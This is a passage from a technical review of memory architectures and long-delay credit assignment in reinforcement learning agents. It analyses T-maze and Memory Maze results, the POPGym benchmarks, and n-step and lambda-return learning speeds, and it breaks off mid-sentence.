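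Experiments suggest that relaying information through the cache is unreliable. In *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022) trained Transformer-XL to copy a sequence of symbols split into segments, with a cache as long as one segment. The model copied perfectly with a single segment, but with nine it did little better than a transformer with no memory. The cache shrank along with the segments, so a shorter reach may explain part of the drop.

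### Beyond the reach

Whatever a policy manages within its reach, it can do nothing with information from further back. Call the reach $R$. The action probabilities depend only on the last $R$ steps:

$$\pi(a \mid h_{1:t}) = f(a,\, h_{t-R+1:t}).$$

Now take two histories, $h$ and $h'$, that agree over the last $R$ steps but differ before that, and suppose that the right action is $a$ after $h$ and $a'$ after $h'$. The policy gives the same probabilities in both cases, so

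$$\pi(a \mid h) + \pi(a' \mid h') = \pi(a \mid h) + \pi(a' \mid h) \le 1.$$

The two terms on the left are the policy's chances of acting correctly in the two histories. They can't both be above one half, so the policy errs at least half the time in at least one history. If the histories are equally likely, its average success rate is at most 50%. With $k$ equally likely histories that each call for a different action, that rate is at most $1/k$.

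The argument makes no assumption about the weights, the learning algorithm or the amount of training, so changing them won't help. The only exception arises because the last $R$ steps include the agent's own actions and their effects. An agent can make the two histories differ within the reach if it leaves a mark while it still remembers the cue, and renews the mark before the mark leaves the window. In the passive T-maze, the agent can't do this without a penalty, because it has to move right at every step of the corridor.

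The transformer that solved this maze at 1,500 steps had the whole episode in its window. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues, 2023) tested a decision transformer whose window was shorter than some of the mazes. It succeeded every time at 90 steps and exactly half the time at 480 and 900, as expected of a policy that can no longer see which of two equally likely cues it was given.

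A recurrent state has no such edge. If the difference that the cue makes to the hidden state shrinks by 1% per step, almost as much of it is left after 501 steps as after 500. The policy makes more mistakes as noise drowns out what remains, and training can delay this by making the network more sensitive to small differences. A transformer policy can instead be perfect when the cue is $R$ steps old and at chance one step later, so tests on slightly shorter episodes may give no warning. (Language agents can lose an instruction just as abruptly when something shortens their context.)

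### When fading is cheaper than a window

A fading memory can also be much cheaper to learn with. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, prove this for one of the simplest kinds, a running average of the observations:

$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda)\,y_t.$$

Each observation $y_t$ is a list with a 1 in the position for what the agent saw and 0 everywhere else. The forgetting factor $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means slower forgetting. The T-maze has four possible observations, so the memory trace $z_t$ is four numbers, no matter how long the corridor is.

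They bound the error of an agent that learns to predict values from $n$ recorded episodes. The bound includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{H/n}$, where $H$ measures how many different functions the agent has to choose between (the logarithm of the number needed to approximate them all). To keep this term small, the number of episodes has to grow in proportion to $H$.

A learner with a sliding window of $m$ steps can assign a separate value to every possible window, so $H$ is proportional to $4^m$. The window must span the corridor, so $H$ grows at least as fast as $4^k$ for a corridor of length $k$. With a slowly fading trace, $H$ grows no faster than $k^3$. The table compares these bounds without constant factors and shows the cue's remaining weight in the trace at the end of the corridor.

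| Corridor length $k$ | Growth with a window, $4^k$ | Growth with a slow trace, $k^3$ | Cue's final weight, $\lambda = 1/2$ | Cue's final weight, $\lambda = (k-1)/k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.039 |
| 20 | $10^{12}$ | 8,000 | 0.000001 | 0.019 |
| 100 | $10^{60}$ | 1 million | $10^{-30}$ | 0.004 |

The result needs a smoothness condition. The predicted value $f(z)$ has to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that for some constant $L$ and any two traces,

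$$|f(z) - f(z')| \le L\,\|z - z'\|.$$

Without this condition the trace would have no advantage. If $\lambda$ is a fraction such as 9/10, no two finite histories produce the same trace, so an arbitrary function of the trace could treat every history separately, like an unlimited window. Eberhard's plain-language article *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2025) describes $L$ as a limit on how far the function can zoom in.

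In the T-maze with $\lambda = (k-1)/k$, the traces left by the two cues differ by at least $\sqrt{2}/(ek)$ at the junction, so $L$ only has to grow in proportion to $k$. With $\lambda$ below one half, the cue fades so fast that $L$ has to grow exponentially in $k$, and learning with the trace is no more efficient than learning with a window. Eberhard and colleagues also prove that any task that can be learned efficiently with windows can be learned efficiently with traces.

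The exponential growth comes from treating every possible window as unrelated to the others. It doesn't apply to transformers in general, because a transformer uses the same weights at every step and can learn a rule such as "find the coloured square". If it did apply, a transformer could never have solved a 1,500-step maze.

Eberhard and colleagues also tested neural networks trained with PPO. Some agents received the latest $k$ observations side by side, and others received the current observation and one slow trace. The agents with a trace did better in long corridors, where the input to the other network becomes very large. But the experimenters gave them an advantage by setting $\lambda$ from the known length of the corridor, which wouldn't be possible in an unfamiliar task. The T-maze also suits a running average, because everything between the cue and the junction looks the same.

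### Carrying a learned summary forward

A running average treats a crucial cue the same as a stretch of blank corridor. A network can instead learn what to carry past the window. The recurrent memory transformer of Bulatov and colleagues adds a few vectors, called memory tokens, to each segment. The memory tokens at the end of a segment can attend to everything in it, and their final values become the starting memory of the next segment, so the number of layers no longer limits how far back the network can see. The memory also takes less space, because the network stores $m$ vectors in total, while Transformer-XL would store $m$ for every layer.

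The resulting network is recurrent, but it updates its memory only once per segment. With 32-step segments, a cue seen at the start of a 500-step maze passes through 15 updates by the end. If each update keeps 90% of the signal, about a fifth is left, whereas 500 updates at the same rate would leave practically nothing.

The cutoff argument now applies to the summary. If two histories differ only in the distant past, the policy can act differently in them when their summaries differ. If the summaries are the same, the policy is again wrong at least half the time in one of the two histories.

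Bulatov and colleagues backpropagated through the memory tokens across up to four segments. In the copying task with many segments, their model kept copying perfectly where Transformer-XL failed. It also beat Transformer-XL when they stopped the gradient between segments, so part of the benefit comes from having somewhere to store information.

Cherepanov and colleagues applied this design to agents that learn by imitating a fixed set of episodes. Their Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory (RATE) combines memory tokens, a Transformer-XL cache and a "memory retention valve". The valve addresses a problem specific to tasks like the T-maze, where the network has to rewrite its memory many times while nothing happens and can lose some of the cue each time. It uses attention to build the next memory from the newly written tokens, with the old tokens as queries, so the old memory influences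 what the next one contains.

With agents that trained on five segments of 30 steps, the valve made a large difference in longer mazes:

| Length of the T-maze | RATE | RATE without the valve |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 360 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 600 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Four other versions of the valve did worse, including one that swapped the roles of the old and new tokens and performed at chance even at 150 steps. When RATE trained on mazes of up to 900 steps, it succeeded every time at those lengths and still did well at 9,600 steps. An agent with only a Transformer-XL cache did about as badly as the decision transformer, which is further evidence that relaying information through a cache is hard to learn.

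Cherepanov and colleagues also offer a proof that the valve preserves a minimum share of the memory at each update:

$$1 - \sqrt{2\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{m}\right)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of memory tokens, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how well the new content lines up with the old. With two or more tokens, this share is zero or negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The evidence for the valve comes from the experiments. One replaced the memory tokens with random noise after training. The agent still walked to the junction but turned the correct way only half the time, so it had clearly stored the cue in those tokens.

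### Choosing which observations to keep

In December 2025, Nangue Tasse and colleagues published a method that stores original observations instead of a summary, so the cue doesn't fade while it is in memory. The agent that solved the million-step maze with memory for only two observations used this method.

A transformer's computation per decision grows with at least the square of the number of observations it attends to. Here that number is two, whereas a sliding window for the longest maze would have to hold a million, so the saving in computation can be very large. Two slots are also enough in the active T-maze, where any fixed window can lose the cue during training because an agent that moves slowly can push it arbitrarily far into the past.

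The method also worked on a simulated robot arm that sees its goal for only two steps after each change. In training, the goal changed every 50 steps. An agent with four slots did better than one with a window of 50 observations, and it could still reach the goal in a test that required remembering the goal for a million steps. The success rate of the agent with the 50-observation window quickly fell to zero.

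However, discarding an observation is an action with delayed consequences, like writing on the notepad in the five-step maze, so the agent has a credit-assignment problem that an agent with a long enough window doesn't have. The slots also suit tasks in which only a few observations matter. To count the cards in a long deal, the agent would need a slot for nearly every card, while a summary could hold the running count.

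### A summary of fixed size

The most thorough test of a bounded summary is the October 2026 work by Wang and colleagues, whose Recurrent Summary Memory stores up to 32 recent steps in a buffer and everything older in four summary tokens. When the buffer is full, the network writes a new summary from the old one and the buffer, replaces the old summary and empties the buffer. The numbers that it has to store come to

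$$4\,[Md + 2L(C + 2M)d] + 12 = 249{,}868 \text{ bytes}$$

for $M = 4$ summary tokens, width $d = 256$, $L = 3$ layers and $C = 32$ steps. This is about 250 KB however long the task runs. A transformer with the full history needs 24.58 MB after 4,000 steps, about a hundred times as much.

Wang and colleagues trained each agent on tasks of at most 500 steps, then ran it for 4,000 steps without further training. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door, which stay in the same places. This task differs from the Key-to-Door task with apples. In the other, the agent must reach a series of goals in a hidden maze with scrambled controls. The table shows averages over three training runs.

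| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Doors, first 500 steps | Doors, last 500 steps | Maze goals, last 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer and summary | 250 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| Full history | 24.58 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Memo (keeps every summary) | 3.24 MB | 29.6 | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| Sliding window, 40 steps | 246 KB | 24.1 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Buffer without summary | 250 KB | 2.0 | 2.9 | 19.2 |

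In the key-and-door task, the full-history agent's rate ended about where it started, while Memo's fell by almost two thirds. In the maze, both agents reached almost no goals by the end, even though they had access to more of the past than the others. The old information was still within reach, so this wasn't a cutoff. Both agents faced much longer contexts than they had seen in training, while the buffer and summary always gave the network the same 40 positions. The GRU also held up well and needed about one eightieth of the space, so an engineer short of memory might well prefer it.

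The sliding window did surprisingly well in the first 500 steps compared with the buffer without a summary. By the calculation above, its three layers give it a reach of about 120 steps, so it may have relayed the key's location. It may also have refreshed its memory by revisiting the key, which it did about every 21 steps (24 doors in 500 steps). The buffer without a summary loses everything each time it empties. In a passive T-maze with a 128-cell corridor, the agent using it succeeded 51% of the time, while the buffer with a summary, the full history, Memo and the GRU all scored 100%.

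Wang and colleagues confirmed that the agent uses its summary by swapping it for one from another room, after which the agent tended to go to the other room's key first. In a card-counting task, their agent answered 98.9% of questions correctly, compared with 91.4% when the gradient was cut at every rewrite of the summary and 68.0% with no summary. About three quarters of the summary's benefit therefore remained without any gradient through it, close to the two thirds that Li and colleagues found with their drone.

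Replacing the summary worked better than adding to it. When each rewrite was added to the old summary, its numbers drifted steadily in one direction, and the agent did worse in the maze than the agent with no summary. Adapting to change was harder for every design. When the key and door moved every 500 steps, the agent with a replaceable summary recovered in only about a third of the layouts, though it opened an average of 9.4 doors in each new layout and the other agents opened fewer than two.

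The fixed size applies only when the agent acts. Training still replays whole tasks and backpropagates through every rewrite, so it needs more memory as tasks get longer. Training tasks were also limited to 500 steps, so no agent practised keeping information through more than 15 rewrites, whereas the 4,000-step runs required 124.

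## What do Memory Maze, POPGym and newer benchmarks show about trained memory?

Most of the tests so far used a corridor and a single cue. An agent that moves around a building has to remember several things at once, such as how the rooms connect, what is in them and where it is now. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced the Memory Maze benchmark to test this kind of memory.

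### Memory Maze

In Memory Maze, the agent walks through a randomly generated maze that contains three to six coloured objects. It sees a 64×64-pixel first-person image whose border matches the colour of the object it should find next. Touching that object earns a reward of 1 and changes the border to the colour of a new target. Touching any other object does nothing. The maze stays the same for the whole episode, so an agent that remembers the maze can take the shortest path to each target, while an agent without memory has to search again.

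Pasukonis and colleagues wanted the Memory Maze score to reflect memory rather than exploration or credit assignment. In many older tasks, the agent starts far from the goal and rarely reaches it by chance. In Memory Maze, it sometimes starts close to the right object, so it soon learns to walk to a target it can see and can then improve by remembering. The reward comes as soon as the agent reaches the target, which keeps credit assignment fairly short (at most about 225 steps in the largest maze, by the estimate of Ni and colleagues). Unlike the older DeepMind Lab tasks, Memory Maze has no skyline to navigate by, so the agent has to keep track of its own position.

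The human scores come from one person, who practised for several episodes and then played ten at each maze size. The player found targets faster as each episode went on, which you would expect if memory matters. The oracle is an agent that sees the full map from the start.

| | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
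| Oracle | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer, empty state at the start of each segment | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, state carried between segments | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| The same, also trained to predict object locations | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

IMPALA is a model-free agent with an LSTM. Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts the agent's future observations and rewards, and then trains its policy on imagined experience. All the agents trained for 100 million steps.

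Carrying the hidden state from one training segment to the next helped Dreamer at every size, even though the gradient still stopped at each cut. The last row is more informative. Extra training to predict where the objects are brought Dreamer up to the human score in the 11 × 11 maze and added 16 points in the 13 × 13 maze. The hidden state evidently had room for more of the map than Dreamer normally kept there, so at these sizes the training signal was a bigger limit than capacity. (The extra training uses the true object locations, which an agent wouldn't normally have.)

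### World models with longer memories

Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, replaced the GRU in Dreamer's world model with a state space model, a recurrent network whose state changes linearly:

$$x_n = A\,x_{n-1} + B\,u_n.$$

Here $x_n$ is the hidden state, $u_n$ is the input, and $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices that stay the same at every step. The starting values of $A$ help preserve the history, and linearity lets a GPU process many steps in parallel. The resulting agent, Recall to Imagine (R2I), beat the human score in all but the largest maze.

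In tasks that depend heavily on memory, the policy also needed access to the network's hidden state. Learning worked when the policy received the hidden state itself, but could break down when it received only the network's output, which can differ from what the hidden state contains.

The best scores so far come from an agent that keeps learning while it plays. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) starts each test episode with a copy of the trained agent and updates its weights at every step. Half the data for these updates comes from the current episode and half from earlier training, which keeps the agent from overfitting to the few places it has seen. The weights then store information about the current maze that would normally have to fit into the hidden state.

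| Agent | Training steps | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 400 million | 26.5 | 35.0 | 36.5 | 27.5 |
| DreamerV3, recurrent world model | 100 million | 32.7 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| TWISTER, transformer world model | 100 million | 28.2 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 23.1 |
| R2I | 100 million | 32.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| R2I | 400 million | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
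| R2I, learning during the episode | 400 million | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |
| Human | | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |

In the largest maze, learning during the episode raised R2I's score from 62% to 80% of the human score. The benefit grew as the agent saw more of the maze, and by the end of the episode the agent was collecting rewards 54% faster than the ordinary agent. In a two-dimensional version of the task, extra updates on old training data alone made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come just from more computation. But an episode took 39 minutes, compared with about 17 minutes for a person playing at four steps per second.

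The two-dimensional version also helps to show how much of the difficulty is memory. The agent sees the 3 × 3 squares around it from above, so a place always looks the same, whereas in the three-dimensional original its appearance depends on the direction the agent is facing. After 100 million steps in the largest maze, R2I reached 55% of the oracle's score in two dimensions but only 23% in three. Since both versions require the agent to remember a maze of the same size, a good part of the shortfall in the original probably comes from recognising places and working out where they are, rather than from remembering them.

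### Why GRUs won on POPGym

*POPGym* (2023) compares 13 model-free baselines on 46 small environments, which Cherepanov and colleagues describe as a mix of short reactive tasks and long memory puzzles. The GRU was the best general-purpose memory, followed by the LSTM. The plain recurrent network offered the best trade-off between performance and efficiency. Older recurrent networks beat linear transformers and other modern designs, including some that do better in supervised learning.

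POPGym's results look like the opposite of the long-corridor results because most of its tasks need much shorter memory. In the corridors, a transformer remembered a cue for 1,500 steps and an LSTM began to fail at 250. In POPGym, balancing a pole with hidden velocities takes about two steps of memory, and so does Repeat First if the agent can see its own last action. Samsami and colleagues picked out three of the most memory-intensive tasks and put their requirements at up to 64 steps for Repeat Previous, 104 for the easy and medium versions of Autoencode, and 208 for the easy and medium versions of Concentration. An LSTM or a GRU can still carry information over these lengths, so a transformer's ability to reach back 1,000 steps in one read is of little use.

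Also, the only transformers in the comparison were linear ones, which simplify attention so that they can add each step to a running table of fixed size and then discard the step. They therefore have to compress the past much as a GRU does, and their poor results are weak evidence of how well a transformer that can look up the original cue would do.

Even the longest of these figures overstates what some agents remembered. In Concentration, a card-matching task, the model-free agents with memory did no better than a network without memory. Samsami and colleagues conclude that these agents all settled on a strategy that doesn't use memory, and that fewer than 208 steps are probably needed to do fairly well. R2I did somewhat better than that strategy in the medium version. It also beat all 13 baselines in the two easier versions of Autoencode and the two harder versions of Repeat Previous,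 so the GRU's lead holds only among the agents POPGym compared.

### The same game with and without hidden information

A low score on a memory task could mean that the agent forgot something or that it never learned to play. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* separates these cases with ten simple video games, each with a fully observable and a partially observable version, which the paper calls twins. The twins have the same rules, rewards and image format. In Battleship, for example, the fully observable twin displays the result of every earlier shot, while the partially observable twin displays a result only for the square under the cursor, so the agent has to remember the others.

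Let $J$ be the average return, $f$ the memory network, $\pi$ the policy, $\mathcal M$ the fully observable game and $\mathcal P$ its partially observable twin. The paper defines two measures:

$$\text{Observability Gap} = J(f,\pi,\mathcal M) - J(f,\pi,\mathcal P),$$

$$\text{Memory Bias} = J(f,\pi,\mathcal M) - J(\pi,\mathcal M).$$

The Observability Gap is how much an agent with memory loses when it has to infer what it could otherwise see. The Memory Bias is how much better or worse a policy does with a memory network attached when it doesn't need one. It can be negative because the extra network makes training harder, or positive because the network adds parameters that help the policy in other ways. Combining the definitions gives

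$$J(f,\pi,\mathcal P) = J(\pi,\mathcal M) + \text{Memory Bias} - \text{Observability Gap}.$$

Two memory networks can therefore get nearly the same score for different reasons. Gated DeltaNet and MinGRU, two recent recurrent designs, averaged 0.469 and 0.471 on the partially observable games. Gated DeltaNet's Gap was 0.090 smaller, which means it recovered the hidden information better, but its Memory Bias was 0.091 lower, which cancelled out the advantage.

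The paper's raw scores for the medium version of Navigator, a game about finding a path, show why both measures are necessary.

| Network | Fully observable | Partially observable | Memory Bias | Observability Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.86 | −0.19 | – | – |
| Linear recurrent unit | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| GRU | 0.75 | 0.34 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| Transformer | −0.49 | −0.45 | −1.35 | −0.04 |

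The transformer has almost no Gap only because it failed at both versions of the game. A memory-free network scored 0.86 on the fully observable version, so forgetting can't explain the transformer's failure. Someone who saw only the partially observable scores might well have concluded that transformers have poor memory.

All seven memory networks had a negative Memory Bias when results were averaged over all games. In further tests on two games, a larger recurrent state tended to reduce the Gap, while stacking more memory layers eventually made the Bias worse. The linear recurrent unit had the best overall return, but according to the paper, different network sizes could change the ranking. A standard transformer is also at a disadvantage in long tasks, according to the paper, because it has no recurrent state to carry from one stretch of training to the next.

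### Value estimates that depend on irrelevant history

The fully observable games also make it possible to check what a memory network is paying attention to. The current image contains everything that matters, so earlier images should have no effect on the estimated action values. The paper measures their effect with Recall Density. For a trajectory that ends at step $n$, the share belonging to the observation at step $t$ is

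$$\delta_Q(t) = \frac{\sum_a \left\lVert \partial Q(\hat s_n, a)/\partial o_t \right\rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_a \left\lVert \partial Q(\hat s_n, a)/\partial o_i \right\rVert_1},$$

where $\hat s_n$ is the output of the memory network. The numerator is how strongly the action values respond to small changes in one old image, and the denominator is the total response to all images. The Recall Density is the average of these shares over many trajectories, rescaled so that episodes of different lengths can be compared.

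In a fully observable game, all the density should fall on the latest image, but images from the first two thirds of the episode had a substantial share in every game and with every memory network. The paper calls this value smearing. It occurred even though the networks had a direct connection that bypassed the memory, so the policy could have ignored the past. It also occurred with two other learning algorithms, PPO and DQN. In a pole-balancing game, it remained when the discount factor was zero and the network had to predict only the next reward, so errors in long-term value estimates can't be the whole cause.

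Smearing may do little harm in familiar situations. An earlier image of the pole is a fairly good guide to its current position, so a network can use both the earlier and current images and still predict accurately. This stops working when the usual relation between past and present no longer holds. Recall Density also measures only relative sensitivity, so a network with 60% of its density on old images could still be only weakly sensitive to them.

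### One strange observation, a hundred steps later

The same paper tested whether smearing affects decisions by recording trajectories from trained agents, adding noise to a single image and feeding the altered recording back through the network. In the pole-balancing game, the noise could still change the linear recurrent unit's top-ranked action 50 and 100 steps later, an effect the paper calls recurrent state contamination.

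A strange image changes the hidden state, and the updates that carry a cue forward also carry this change forward. A network with long memory therefore retains disturbances for longer, unless it has learned to recognise and discard them. It has little opportunity to learn this if training never includes such images.

Noise could also have disrupted the part of the network that processes each image, so a second test shuffled the first few images of an episode, which kept each image familiar and changed only the order. The later action values still changed. This also happened with a transformer, which has no recurrent state to contaminate but can attend to the shuffled images. The images would stop affecting a transformer once they left its context.

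These tests measured changes in action values and preferred actions, not lost reward. The agent was also replaying a recording, so it couldn't notice a bad action's effects and recover. The paper didn't test agents with world models or language models. Still, if one bad image changes an agent's action 100 steps later, the agent has a problem that wouldn't show up in its average score in ordinary episodes.

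### When the old cue is wrong

Shchendrigin and colleagues used the Endless T-Maze to test whether agents can replace old information once it stops being useful. Each corridor in the maze begins with a new cue. The reward is 1 for a correct turn, −1 for a wrong turn and −0.01 for every other step. The corridors either all have the same length or vary randomly in length up to a maximum.

They compared five agents: the LSTM; the gated transformer; Fast and Forgetful Memory, in which old information fades at set rates; Stable Hadamard Memory, which scales its stored numbers up or down at each step; and a network with no memory. The table gives the share of episodes in which each agent got every turn right, with corridors of exactly 10 steps or up to 10 steps.

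| Corridors | LSTM | Fast and Forgetful | Stable Hadamard | Gated transformer | No memory | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3, fixed length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 10, fixed length | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.001 |
| 1, random length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 3, random length | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
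| 10, random length | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.001 |

Shchendrigin and colleagues explain the LSTM's success by its learned forget gate, which can stay near 1 most of the time and drop to near 0 when a new cue appears, erasing the old cue in a single step. Fast and Forgetful Memory can't adjust its forgetting to when a cue arrives, which may be why it did well only when the corridors had a fixed length. A transformer with cached states keeps the old cue alongside the new one, so it has to learn which to read.

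The best support for this explanation comes from comparing different recurrent networks. One with no gates succeeded in only a few of the settings. A GRU worked with different numbers of corridors and, to a limited extent, different lengths. The LSTM worked better than the GRU on new lengths.

The case against cached states is much weaker. The gated transformer was no better than guessing even with a single corridor, so its failures with three or ten are weak evidence about rewriting. The cache held 100 steps, so the cue was within reach. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that the transformer trains poorly when rewards are rare. But *ALER* trained the same kind of transformer in another 10-step corridor with the same rewards, where a symbol on the way could reverse the meaning of the cue. The transformer succeeded every time, while the LSTM succeeded 84% of the time. *ALER* had tuned every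 network's settings for that task, but its Endless T-Maze results for the transformer came from the earlier settings. Better tuning might therefore have changed the ranking in the Endless T-Maze too.

The agents in the original comparison also differed in more than their memory. They ran on three software frameworks, and the LSTM agent's bonus for varied actions was initially 100 times as large as the others'. A few scores of 0.00 are hard to explain by poor memory alone. An agent that remembered the first cue and never replaced it would still get all three turns right a quarter of the time. Fast and Forgetful Memory's score of zero therefore suggests that the agent often didn't complete the corridors.

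Shchendrigin and colleagues describe their results as averages and standard errors over ten runs, but they list the LSTM's success rate with five fixed corridors of 10 steps as 0.69 ± 0.31. A success rate can't have a standard error that large over ten runs, so the figure either comes from about three runs or is a standard deviation.

Later results also show that a forget gate that reacts to each observation isn't strictly necessary. *ALER* reports that S5, a state space model, had a success rate of at least 0.80 in all 16 versions of the Endless T-Maze. The linear part of S5 forgets at learned rates that don't depend on what the agent sees. The latest cue has had the least time to fade, so the layers that read the memory can learn to rely on the strongest trace.

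The LSTM succeeded only in fairly short corridors. *ALER* trained agents on ten 10-step corridors and tested them on longer ones. The LSTM completed fewer than half of the episodes at 20 steps and none at 30. An episode requires ten correct turns in a row, so an agent that is right 93% of the time completes only about half of its episodes. The paper's new agent, an LSTM with ten added memory slots, can overwrite one slot without disturbing the others much. It succeeded every time at 30 steps. One write was enough to store a new cue. A simple classifier could read the cue from the slots with 52% accuracy before the write and 99% after it.

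### Color-Cubes and the problem of a zero

In Color-Cubes, the second task of Shchendrigin and colleagues, the agent has to find cubes of given colours on a small grid, one after another, while cubes occasionally jump to new squares. It sees the colours only at the start of each search and when a cube jumps. In the hardest version, the agent sees the new positions after a jump but not the colours, so it has to work out which cube moved.

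With one cube, the gated transformer and both structured memories succeeded every time, while the LSTM succeeded in 52% of episodes. With three cubes and three searches, every agent scored zero, even when each jump revealed all the colours. Shchendrigin and colleagues take this to mean that the agents' memories fail when a task requires more than forgetting.

That may be true, but the agents would also score zero if they never learned to search for three cubes in a row. A fully observable version of the task, in which the agent always sees the colours, would distinguish these explanations. If that agent also scores zero, the difficulty is something other than memory.

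*ALER* found a clear case where the rewards discourage an agent from trying. In a corridor that ends in eight branches, an agent that guesses has an expected reward of −0.75 before step penalties, while one that never chooses a branch loses only 0.20 in total. Most of the networks scored below the 12.5% expected from guessing, though the cue contained only three bits.

### Reading a length from a score

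An agent can score well in a 3,000-step maze without remembering for 3,000 steps, because it keeps returning to the same objects. R2I reached about 60 targets per episode in the 13 × 13 maze, or one every 50 steps. With five objects, each becomes the target again after about 250 steps on average, and the agent may pass it in between. In bsuite's one-bit memory task, Samsami and colleagues found that R2I could remember for only about 100 steps, even though they trained it separately for that test.

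The length also depends on how quickly the agent finds targets. In the 15 × 15 maze, the human player found a target every 59 steps, so about 355 steps passed between two requests for the same object. After 100 million training steps, R2I needed 197 steps per target, which lengthens the interval to nearly 1,200. A slower agent therefore has to remember for longer, and a small improvement in navigation can also make the memory problem easier.

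A more direct method is to have a separate network try to read the wall layout or the object locations from the agent's hidden state, without changing how that state is computed. Pasukonis and colleagues provide recorded trajectories for this purpose. The method can reveal what the agent has stored even if its policy makes poor use of it, but it doesn't show whether the policy uses that information.

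None of these benchmarks varies the credit-assignment length while keeping the memory length fixed. In Memory Maze, Burchi and colleagues' agents imagine only 15 steps ahead and rely on value estimates for later rewards. Reaching a target usually takes more than 15 steps, so better value estimates could raise the score with no change in memory. R2I improved on DreamerV3 both in the one-bit memory task and in a bsuite task where the first action determines a delayed reward, so it is also hard to attribute a higher maze score to memory alone.

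A fully observable twin is useful in many tasks because it keeps the same delay between action and reward, so an agent that solves the twin can handle that delay when it sees everything. The twin is less useful when part of the task is to gather information, because it can remove that part. In the Active T-Maze, a fully observable twin would show the goal from the start, so the agent would no longer need to fetch the cue, and the credit-assignment length would fall from the whole episode to one step. The Observability Gap would then include the difficulty of learning to fetch the cue as well as that of remembering it.

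## Which methods help when the reward comes long after the action?

An agent that can always see its key can still take thousands of episodes to learn that picking it up was worthwhile. One-step updates and discounting both slow this learning, and unrelated rewards between the pickup and the delayed reward can hide the pickup's effect.

### One reward, 500 steps later

Suppose picking up the key at step 1 earns a reward of 1 at step 500, nothing else earns a reward, and there is no discount. The agent takes the same path in every episode. Its value estimates all start at 0, and after each episode it moves each one a tenth of the way towards a target.

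With one-step updates, the first episode raises only the last step's estimate, and the first step's estimate stays at exactly 0 until episode 500.

An n-step return uses the actual rewards for $n$ steps and an estimate only after that:

$$G_{t:t+n} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(S_{t+n}).$$

With $n = 50$, information about the reward moves back 50 steps per episode. The lambda return averages the n-step returns of all lengths, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra step:

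$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t-1} \lambda^{n-1} G_{t:t+n} + \lambda^{T-t-1} G_t.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the one-step target, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the full return, which is the target the Monte Carlo method used in the drive-home example.

| Target | Weight of the actual reward in the first step's target | First episode that changes the first step's estimate | Episodes until that estimate reaches 0.5 |
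|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0 | 500 | about 5,000 |
| 50-step | 0 | 10 | 97 |
| Lambda return, λ = 0.9 | $10^{-23}$ | 1, but by a negligible amount | about 500 |
| Lambda return, λ = 0.99 | 0.7% | 1 | 55 |
| Lambda return, λ = 0.999 | 61% | 1 | 11 |
| Full return | 100% | 1 | 7 |

The first row could be much worse. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, prove that the number of temporal-difference updates can grow exponentially with the delay. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, it grows only in proportion to the delay in this corridor. But if the learning rate on the $k$th update is $1/k$, as when computing an ordinary average, a delay of just 20 steps already takes hundreds of millions of episodes. (An agent that replays old experience makes more updates per episode, so it needs fewer episodes.)

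The task is the same for all six targets, with a credit-assignment length of 500 in every row, and only the speed of learning differs. None of the targets helps with discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct value of the first step is still less than 0.007.

### Rewards in between

The full return looks best here only because the corridor contains no other rewards. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, studied what happens when it does. In their Active Visual Match task, the agent first has to find a coloured square in a two-room maze, for no reward. It then collects apples for 30 seconds, or 450 steps, and finally has to choose the matching colour. They estimate the ratio of signal to noise in the policy updates for the first phase as

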